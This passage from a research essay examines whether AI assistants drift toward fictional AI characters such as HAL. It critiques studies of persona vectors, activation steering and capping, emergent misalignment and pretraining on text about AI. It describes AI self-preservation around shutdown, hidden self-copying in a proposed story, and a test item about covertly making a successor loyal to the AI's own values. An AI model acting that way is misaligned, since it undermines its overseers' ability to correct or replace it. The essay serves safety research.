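Removing the average direction necessarily causes some of this widening, because the six remainders then add up to zero and must point away from each other overall. If they are equally long, their average cosine is −1/5, which corresponds to an angle of about 102°. The lawyer and the law professor are therefore still closer than a typical pair. Removing the average also makes the corrected similarity depend on which characters are in the set. An assistant compared with HAL, a poet and a pirate may seem to lean toward HAL simply because HAL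 is the only machine on the list.

The same problem may affect a result from Lu and colleagues, who report that each role's vector had a cosine above 0.99 between Gemma's base and post-trained versions. In the models that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues studied, activations with and without a role prompt already had cosines of 0.98 to 0.99, because most of a model's activations stay the same whatever role it plays. If Gemma is similar, 0.99 is weak evidence that both versions represent a particular character in the same way. The cosines for the principal components are better evidence, because Lu and colleagues subtracted the average vector first.

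### A fairer comparison

A better test starts with a cleaner measure of drift. Researchers could follow one conversation with the shutdown discussion from the running example and another with the neutral discussion of tomatoes, matched for length. They would then ask the same questions in separate copies of both and calculate

d = average over questions of (activations after shutdown − activations after tomatoes).

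The subtraction removes the content of the questions and the general effect of length. The researchers can then compare d with vectors for several kinds of character and text.

| Comparison vector | How to build it | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI characters | Prompt for a robot that accepts being switched off | Drift toward AI characters in general |
| Human counterparts | Prompt for a prisoner, a spy and a hostage | An ordinary human fear or motive |
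| Fantastical counterparts | Prompt for a ghost bound to a house | A general shift into fantasy |
| Storytelling | Have the model narrate a story about someone else | A shift into fiction without a new character |
| Incoherent text | Use broken and repetitive replies | Degradation |
| User echo | Have the model restate the user's views as its own | Mirroring |
| Random directions | Subtract one ordinary reply's activations from another's | A match by chance |

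The default Assistant belongs in the comparison too, to detect a return to default.

A direct way to compare two characters is to use the difference between them. If h is HAL's vector and p is the prisoner's, the drift's lean toward HAL is

lean = d · (h − p) / |h − p|².

Subtracting p from h removes whatever HAL and the prisoner share. A lean of 1 means that the model has moved toward HAL by the full distance between the two characters. In the example with the rogue AI and the poet, the difference is (0, 4) and the lean is 0.4 / 16 = 0.025. A model that moved all the way from the Assistant to the rogue AI would have a lean of 0.5.

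One such contrast isn't enough, because HAL is a machine and the prisoner is human. An assistant that had been playing a human tutor and returned to its default would also lean toward HAL. Comparing HAL with a robot that accepts being switched off avoids this problem, since both are machines. If the drift leans toward HAL in both comparisons, it is much harder to explain as an ordinary human fear or a return to default.

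The user-echo vector is the least familiar of these measures, but it has a partial precedent. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) built a direction for the role of a user and tracked models that were simulating users in 100 conversations. The models' position along this direction fell as the conversations went on. An echo vector would have a narrower target, the attitude of one particular user. The result also suggests that researchers who use a simulated user should check whether it is drifting too.

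Differences between ordinary replies are a fairer control than random directions, because they vary in the ways that the model's activations do. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size. With 4,096 dimensions that is only 0.016, so almost any vector taken from real activations would give a larger cosine than the control. Differences between characters are concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and if they varied equally in just four, the typical size would be 0.5.

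Testing many characters also makes chance matches likely, as in the earlier example with 20 AI characters. With 275 roles and the same 5% chance for each, a researcher should expect about 14 false matches. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, but they used only six roles, and most of their main differences were large.

One correction is to randomly swap the shutdown and tomato labels within each pair of conversations, recalculate the drift and record the highest lean toward any character on the list. After repeating this thousands of times, the researchers would accept a match only if the real lean was higher than 95% of these maximums. This allows for the size of the list and for similarities between some of the characters.

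### Topic, wording and language

A vector built from HAL's answers about disconnection could represent the topic of disconnection more than HAL's character. An assistant calmly explaining how to turn off a server might then match the vector.

To separate a role from its subject matter, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues had every role answer the same 90 questions, 15 of which came from the role's own field. For each role, they built one vector from those 15 questions and another from the other 75. In Qwen, the average cosine between the two kinds of vector was 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. In Llama, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. Most roles were therefore recognisable even from answers about other subjects. Llama's cashier was an exception, since in one setting only 10% of the vectors from questions outside the cashier's field matched the right role.

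A HAL vector should pass the same test. Researchers could build one version from questions about shutdown and another from questions about unrelated topics, such as soup and holidays. If the two versions don't resemble each other, the first probably represents the topic of shutdown rather than HAL. They should also leave some system prompts and questions out when building the vectors, then check that the vectors can be used to distinguish HAL's answers from the prisoner's on this held-out set.

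Single phrases can also influence a vector. Llama named its role in about a quarter of its answers to role prompts, with phrases such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer". When the researchers rebuilt the vectors without those answers, some vectors shifted, but each still matched its own role. When building a vector for HAL, it would be sensible to exclude answers that contain his name or lines from the film.

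The language has to stay constant too. Yoo and colleagues built the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so noise doesn't explain most of the difference, although nobody checked the machine translations by hand.

The model's default state in each of the other 30 languages was further from the Assistant end of the English axis than its default in English. If a user switched from English to Swahili at turn 10, the assistant would therefore appear to drift even if its character hadn't changed.

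### An identity document as an attractor

Some AI agents receive a long document that describes who they are, much as Paul's system prompt did. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) tested whether such a document has a stable place in a model's activations. The 609-word document, mostly in Russian, described an agent's drives, memory and way of reasoning. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases of it by hand and, for comparison, used seven documents of similar length and layout for other agents, including a financial analyst and a fitness coach.

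Vasilenko ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B once and averaged the model's activations over all the tokens. At a late layer, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.0070 between versions of the original document and 0.0221 between those versions and the other agents' documents. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. Vasilenko had committed the plan to a code repository before collecting the data, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

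The controls are good for such a small study. One used three new documents with the same headings, commands and length as the original but describing different agents. Their distance from the original and its paraphrases was still 0.0182, so layout explains only a small part of the separation.

The reported p-values, all below about 10⁻²⁷, overstate the evidence because they treat 84 distances from only 15 documents as independent. There are 6,435 ways to divide 15 documents into groups of eight and seven, so a test that shuffled whole documents couldn't give a p-value below about 0.00016. A p-value that low would still be convincing evidence that the paraphrases cluster.

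We would expect paraphrases to cluster, though, since they mean the same thing. When Vasilenko wrote seven versions of a document for one of the other agents, they also clustered, at 0.0084 apart. Vasilenko accepts that this is a general property of language models. The versions of the original agent's document were slightly closer together, but that document was also about four times as long.

Length had a larger effect than identity. A five-sentence summary of the original agent was 0.069 from the centre of the group, about three times as far as a full-length document about somebody else. The separation also disappeared when Vasilenko used only the activations at the document's last token. Vasilenko argues that the last token mainly reflects what should come next in the text, but that matters most if the document is supposed to determine how the agent behaves.

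Another part of the study shows how easily reading about a character can be confused with becoming one. Llama's activations were 0.762 from the centre of the group for a neutral prompt and 0.006 for the full document. For a scientific paper about the agent, the distance was 0.268, which is 65% of the way from the neutral prompt to the full document. Vasilenko interprets this as partial movement toward the agent's identity. However, an unrelated paper about protein folding was at 0.347, or 55% of the way, so most of the movement came from reading a long technical text. Similarly, a long conversation about HAL might bring an assistant's activations closer to HAL's without changing the assistant's own character.

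Despite its title, the study doesn't show that an identity is an attractor in the mathematical sense, and Vasilenko explicitly limits the claim to geometry rather than movement. To test for an attractor, researchers would have to push an agent out of character in several ways and see whether its activations returned to the same region. The study couldn't test this because it included no conversations in which an agent could drift and return.

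### Prompted characters and drifted ones

All the tests above assume that a model told to play HAL has similar activations to a model that has drifted into HAL. That may be wrong, because only the prompted model has an instruction to act. The prompted model may also be playing a different version of the character. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited the same trait in several ways, each way gave a working direction, but the directions brought out different aspects of the trait.

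A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B. They made sure it still worked when the model had been told to give opposite answers. Then they replayed a conversation about machine consciousness and tested the direction again.

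The measure still separated true answers from false ones for general facts. But for questions about the conversation's subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences), the classifications flipped, and answers that the researchers counted as false now registered as true. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the classifications flipped back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect, even one about a conscious language model.

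These experiments covered only a few conversations and measured truth rather than character, but they suggest it is risky to assume that a HAL vector from one-question role-play means the same thing at turn 20. Questions about the conversation's own subject are most likely to be affected, such as those about shutdown and successors in the running example.

There is also some evidence that vectors built from prompted role-play can track drift in long conversations. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis from short role-play, and in their case studies of long conversations, models that moved away from the Assistant along this axis also began to behave badly. This supports using the axis to detect a change, but a vector for one specific character must also distinguish movement toward that character from other changes.

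Researchers can check a vector at the point in the conversation where they want to use it. At turn 20, they could make two copies of the conversation, tell the model to play HAL in one and the prisoner in the other, and see whether h − p still separates the two copies. If it doesn't, they shouldn't use it to interpret the drift.

Researchers could also build a second set of vectors without telling the model to play a character. Lampinen and colleagues found similar changes whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or was only given someone else's script. Researchers could therefore write several 20-turn scripts in which an assistant slowly becomes HAL, and matching ones in which it slowly takes on the prisoner's outlook. The activations at the end of each script would give a vector for a character the model had reached gradually. The scripts should cover different topics, or the vectors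 will mostly capture their shared subject matter.

If the drift leans toward HAL with both sets of vectors, the match is unlikely to depend on how the researchers evoked the character. If it leans toward HAL with only one, they can't yet tell which set is wrong. If it leans toward HAL with neither, that is only weak evidence against a drift toward HAL, because the assistant could have reached a version of him that neither the prompts nor the scripts captured.

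Even a close match doesn't show whether the activations caused the HAL-like text or resulted from it. A model reads its own earlier replies, so writing one sentence in the style of HAL may be enough to move its activations toward HAL. These activations could have produced the plea for its successors at turn 20, or they could have resulted from earlier pleas.

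## Changing activations and training data to test for a cause

Researchers can test whether HAL-like activations produce HAL-like text, or only result from it, by changing the activations and checking whether the text changes. They can also change the training text from which the model learned its characters.

### Steering away from the Assistant

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. If h is the list of activations for one token and v is the direction, the model continues its computation with

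h + c·v

instead of h, where c sets the strength. Lu and colleagues did this at a middle layer, for every token, with the Assistant Axis as v. A negative c pushes the model away from the Assistant.

The experiment used 50 roles close to the default, such as lawyer and debugger, because an unsteered model usually plays these while still calling itself an AI. The questions included "What is your name?" When told to be a debugger, unsteered Qwen gave its real name and its maker. With some steering, it became Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more steering, it was called C-17 and prayed to the god of the code.

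The three models took on different mixes of human and nonhuman characters, and strong steering could make them mystical. If moving away from the Assistant were enough to bring out one AI archetype, all three should have started to resemble it. But the axis is only one direction among thousands, so steering along it might miss HAL.

The "mystical" label doesn't show how many of the mystical speakers were AIs. The judge model was told to use this label only for esoteric replies that still referred to something digital or machine-like. But Gemma, steered while playing a courtroom judge, called itself "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft", which refers to nothing digital or machine-like.

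Strong steering can also damage a model's writing, and Lu and colleagues saw output quality fall at high strengths. To test whether the mysticism is specific to this direction, researchers should add vectors of the same length in other directions and check whether the models still turn mystical.

Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, toward the Assistant, using axes taken from their post-trained versions. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers supplied the start of a self-description, such as "My job is to", and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering brought out the helpful human types described earlier, such as consultants. The researchers infer that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters, and that post-training later added other associations, such as being an AI.

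This complicates the archetype explanation, because there is no obvious reason for an assistant derived from human consultants to drift toward HAL. But once post-training has established that this consultant is an AI, whatever the model learned from stories about AIs could start to apply to it.

The evidence for the inference is limited, because people say "My job is to", and a base model would probably continue the phrase in the voice of a person whatever the axis represented. A better opening would state that the speaker is an AI without specifying its purpose.

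Another approach is to teach a model only what it is. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-conceptions. The answers describe the model's identity but contain no preference, intention, value judgment or claim to consciousness. If a model trained on these answers began to express a preference for its successors to survive, it couldn't have copied that preference from them.

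### Capping, and the control it needs

Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when a model strays too far. With v scaled to a length of 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. At position 8, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At position 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the model back to 5.

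The researchers set τ close to the default Assistant's average position and applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that told the models to play harmful characters. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence didn't fall. The researchers had chosen these settings from many combinations based on results from tests like these, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

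In the replayed case studies, capped Qwen still played the information broker, but it refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In another conversation, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while capped Llama identified the distress. These differences are good evidence that leaving the default region contributes to the harm, because the cap was the only deliberate change.

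However, it doesn't identify the character outside that region, because the cap would pull a model back whether it had drifted toward HAL or toward a prophet. Leaving the region also doesn't explain all the harm. If a model had given harmful answers to 80% of the prompts, a 60% reduction would still leave harmful answers to 32%, all written while the cap held the model's activations near the default.

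To test for HAL, researchers need to block movement toward HAL in particular. They could take the direction from the prisoner to HAL, scale it to a length of 1 and call it u. The rule would then limit movement toward HAL:

h ← h − u · max(⟨h, u⟩ − τ, 0).

Here τ would be the highest position the default Assistant normally reaches. In separate runs, the researchers would block other directions, such as those from the prisoner to a spy or to a robot that accepts being switched off.

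Each block should remove the same average amount from the activations. Random directions are too easy a control here as well, because blocking one removes almost nothing.

Suppose that assistants in long conversations about shutdown make 20 statements coded as self-preservation per 100 turns. Suppose also that blocking the HAL direction lowers this to 6, while blocking the spy direction lowers it to 17. The difference of 11 would be good evidence that movement toward HAL contributed to the drift. If both blocks lowered the count to 6, the researchers would have shown only that disturbing the model reduces such talk.

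Researchers should also ask the blocked model to explain how to shut down a server and to summarise the plot of *2001*. If it can't do these things, the block has removed the topic of disconnection along with the character.

Even a clean result would leave the origin of the HAL direction unknown, since it could have formed in pretraining or in post-training.

### Adding and removing text about AI

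*Alignment Pretraining* is the most direct test so far of whether training text about AI affects an assistant's behaviour. The researchers trained four main models. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text without documents about AI, including any that named HAL 9000 or Skynet, the computer system in the Terminator films. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. All four models then received the same post-training.

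The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, which closely resembles the running example, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would spread to them.

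Other versions read the synthetic documents only at the very end of base training. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option on the questions that had matching documents. After post-training, the models had a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
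| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 9.4% |

The base model results show that text about AI can change how a model predicts an AI will act. But the rise from 44.7% to 50.8% is weak evidence of this, because a model guessing at random would choose the bad option half the time. There was no rise on the questions without matching documents. The 73.5% figure and the low figures for well-behaved AIs are much more convincing.

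Post-training then reversed part of the pattern. The model whose training had included text about badly behaved AIs throughout ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to suppress in post-training. If that's right, stories about dangerous machines could sometimes make the finished assistant safer, and knowing that a model was trained on text about HAL wouldn't be enough to predict whether it would move toward HAL's character or away from it. But each model was trained only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

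The filter was also broad, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Many of these were technical, and one was a podcast transcript advertising a course on networking. The gap between the first two rows therefore can't be attributed to fictional machines alone.

A less prominent result is harder to reconcile with the archetype claim. Adding fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than adding the synthetic documents. The researchers note that stories contain a lot of plot and scenery, and that the synthetic documents closely matched the test. They also gave the models personality tests, and most of the differences disappeared after post-training. The models may therefore have learned from the added documents what an AI does in certain dilemmas without acquiring a new overall character.

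*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer to adding a single character. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written list of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained one model with 3 billion parameters on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another on them only near the end. Both then had the same post-training. In moral dilemmas, the first model gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice. The second favoured learning and creativity, as did models trained without the reflections.

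Late exposure thus came too late to change the model's values here, but it did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, late documents had most of the effect of early ones. The two studies used different texts and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a study of HAL would also have to vary the timing of exposure.

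The benefits of the reflections also shrank when the post-training replies didn't express the same character. The researchers had marked every reflection with the same label that later introduced the assistant's replies. Nothing in a novel connects HAL's lines to a future assistant in this way. Their result shows that pretraining can give the Assistant a character when developers deliberately connect the two, but a model would have to connect a fictional character to the Assistant without that help.

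### When narrow training changes the whole character

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, takes much less compute than pretraining and can also reveal which characters a model has already learned. In emergent misalignment, the insecure-code result described at the start, fine-tuning on a narrow task changes much of the model's behavior.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that their models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often such a model misbehaves in general.

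*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature, a direction in a model's activations that responds to a particular kind of content. Steering models toward it made them more misaligned, and steering them away made them less so. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so it can't just be the loss of that training.

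In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where such features come from. In four open models, steering a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for related text and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

This supports a connection between misaligned characters and stories, but the villains in those stories can be human. To support an AI archetype, the documents would have to feature villainous machines more often than equally villainous people. A connection between a feature and a document also doesn't show that the document created the feature. To test that, researchers would have to train a model without those documents and see whether the feature still formed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also leave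 open which parts of the pretraining text produce the directions they traced.

Nadaf tried a blocking experiment like the one described above, but during fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, identical replies after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the replies were the same, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and found that the differences lay in similar subspaces (small sets of directions).

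When Nadaf blocked the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, 0.0% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the block. Blocking a random subspace with the same number of directions had no effect. Adding the reckless directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

These effects are large, but the random control has the weakness described earlier. A few random directions out of 5,120 contain well under 1% of a typical activation's squared length. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style and topic, and blocking those would be a stronger control.

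The block also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the first place. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give a reason why this matters. They measured how often fine-tuned models showed a trait inside and outside the subject they were trained on, and found that the two rates roughly follow

probit(outside) = a + b × probit(inside).

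The probit converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If a were −1 and b were 1, a model that gave bad medical advice 84% of the time would misbehave on other subjects 50% of the time, and a model that gave it 50% of the time would misbehave on them 16% of the time.

The line was similar for models from different families, including Qwen and Llama. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so when the trait spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned less of it. Nadaf's block may have worked the same way. A stronger result would be a model that still gave bad medical advice but behaved well elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues came closer to this by fine-tuning only the later layers, which made unsafe behaviour spread less while the model still learned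 it well in the original subject.

Another of Nadaf's results goes against the usual account. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. In the original experiment, presenting the code as teaching material mostly removed the effect, as we would expect from the persona selection model. The two experiments could differ because of the size of Nadaf's model or the small number of misaligned answers. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small and didn't appear in what the models wrote.

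*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Drift in a long conversation could similarly be either degradation or movement toward an archetype. The paper suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while training it to keep each persona's questionnaire answers the same as before. If the Assistant still moved toward a harmful character while the other personas stayed distinct, the move wouldn't depend on a general collapse.

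Fine-tuning experiments also show that a short test can miss a character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of harmless training can reverse the misalignment. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models that had received such training did better on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when a system prompt about coding resembled their earlier training. A long conversation might bring back a hidden character in the same way. So a normal first reply doesn't show that researchers have removed an archetype.

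### Stories without any AIs

An assistant can also pick up bad behaviour from stories that contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice. When tested in new situations that didn't involve stories, the fine-tuned model gave such advice in 16% of conversations with rude users, but never when users stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

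A second experiment rules out simple copying of dialogue. Helpers in these stories gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language showed that they liked or disliked the work. Kimi K2.6 later chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time if the helpers had liked spreadsheets and 16% if they had disliked them. With neutral stories, the rate was 43%.

The researchers then tested which characters have the most influence. Half of the stories had a helpful character who began talking about bees when told not to do something. The other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows instead. After training, the Assistant mentioned bees about 50% of the time in that situation and crows about 10%. The researchers also swapped the animals, so the result didn't depend on bees being easier to learn. The Assistant takes on more from characters who resemble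 it, which the researchers call the affinity effect.

When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed and crows became more common. This suggests that an assistant that drifts into being cold or sarcastic during a conversation might also take on other habits that its training text associated with cold or sarcastic characters, even if nobody mentioned those habits.

The results make it harder to infer from an assistant's behaviour that it is drifting toward an AI character, because a plan to deceive a rude user might have come from stories about resentful employees. But they could also support the archetype claim. HAL is polite, calm and helpful for much of *2001*, so if the affinity effect also holds in pretraining, he could influence an assistant more than a killer robot that barely talks.

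That remains a guess, because the fine-tuning stories had only human characters and were far more concentrated and repetitive than the fiction in pretraining data.

### A matched pretraining experiment

The decisive experiment would be to train several models on text that is identical except for one AI archetype, then give them the same post-training and the same long conversations. HAL would be a difficult choice because no filter would completely remove the reviews, jokes and essays that mention him. Researchers could instead invent a character and give it a habit as arbitrary as the bees, so that its influence would be easy to recognise.

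The table describes four versions of the training text. The added stories would match in length and style, and the researchers would insert them at the same points.

| Added stories | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| A ship's computer hides copies of itself in lighthouse weather reports to avoid being switched off | The archetype |
| A prisoner hides letters in lighthouse weather reports to avoid execution | Whether a human character has the same effect |
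| A ship's computer sends lighthouse weather reports and accepts being switched off | Whether any AI character has the same effect |
| Sailors read lighthouse weather reports | Whether the extra text alone has an effect |

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses a simpler version of this contrast. One set of its synthetic documents promotes animal welfare without mentioning AI, and the other describes AI assistants as compassionate toward animals. The researchers expected the second set to influence an AI more.

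After post-training, every model would receive the system prompt from the running example and the same user scripts, including the conversation about tomatoes. None of the scripts would mention lighthouses or hidden copies. Blind coders would then count self-preservation codes and look for the lighthouse reports.

The researchers would have to separate drift from a different starting point. Suppose the model that read about the resisting computer goes from 3 self-preservation codes per 100 turns at the start to 15 at turn 20, while the model that read about the sailors goes from 2 to 6. The archetype has increased the drift by

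(15 − 3) − (6 − 2) = 8.

If the first model had instead started at 12 and risen to 15, the difference would be 3 − 4 = −1. The stories would have changed the assistant's character from its first reply without increasing its drift.

If only the first model produced a lighthouse plan at turn 20, it would be very hard to attribute the plan to mirroring, prompt following or post-training, because all the models would have had the same users, prompts and post-training.

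If the experiment found no effect, the researchers would first have to check that the model had learned the character. They could ask it to play the ship's computer and see whether it mentioned the weather reports. They should also vary the number of stories, because a character that makes up 1% of the training text is far more prominent than HAL is on the web. A positive result at that level would show that an archetype can cause drift, but not that HAL does.

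The experiment is expensive but possible. *Alignment Pretraining* puts the cost of training each of its models at about $35,000. Training each of the four versions three times would therefore cost about $420,000, not including writing the stories and running the tests. Each version needs repeated runs because even two models trained on the same text can end up somewhat different.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest of the published studies. Its models had the same post-training and differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. But its synthetic documents covered many kinds of good and bad behaviour instead of one character, and it didn't include matching stories about humans or use long conversations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added one persona and controlled the timing carefully, but its developers wanted the model to have that persona, and they didn't test for drift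 either. *Story Imprinting* has the best-matched characters and uses multi-turn conversations, but it fine-tuned its models on stories about people instead of pretraining them on stories about machines.

Researchers could start filling the largest gap without training new models, because the *Alignment Pretraining* models are public. They could run the same 20-turn conversations with each model and check whether those trained on text about badly behaved AIs change more between the first and last replies. Models of this size may lose coherence in a long conversation, so the coders would also need to count signs of degradation.
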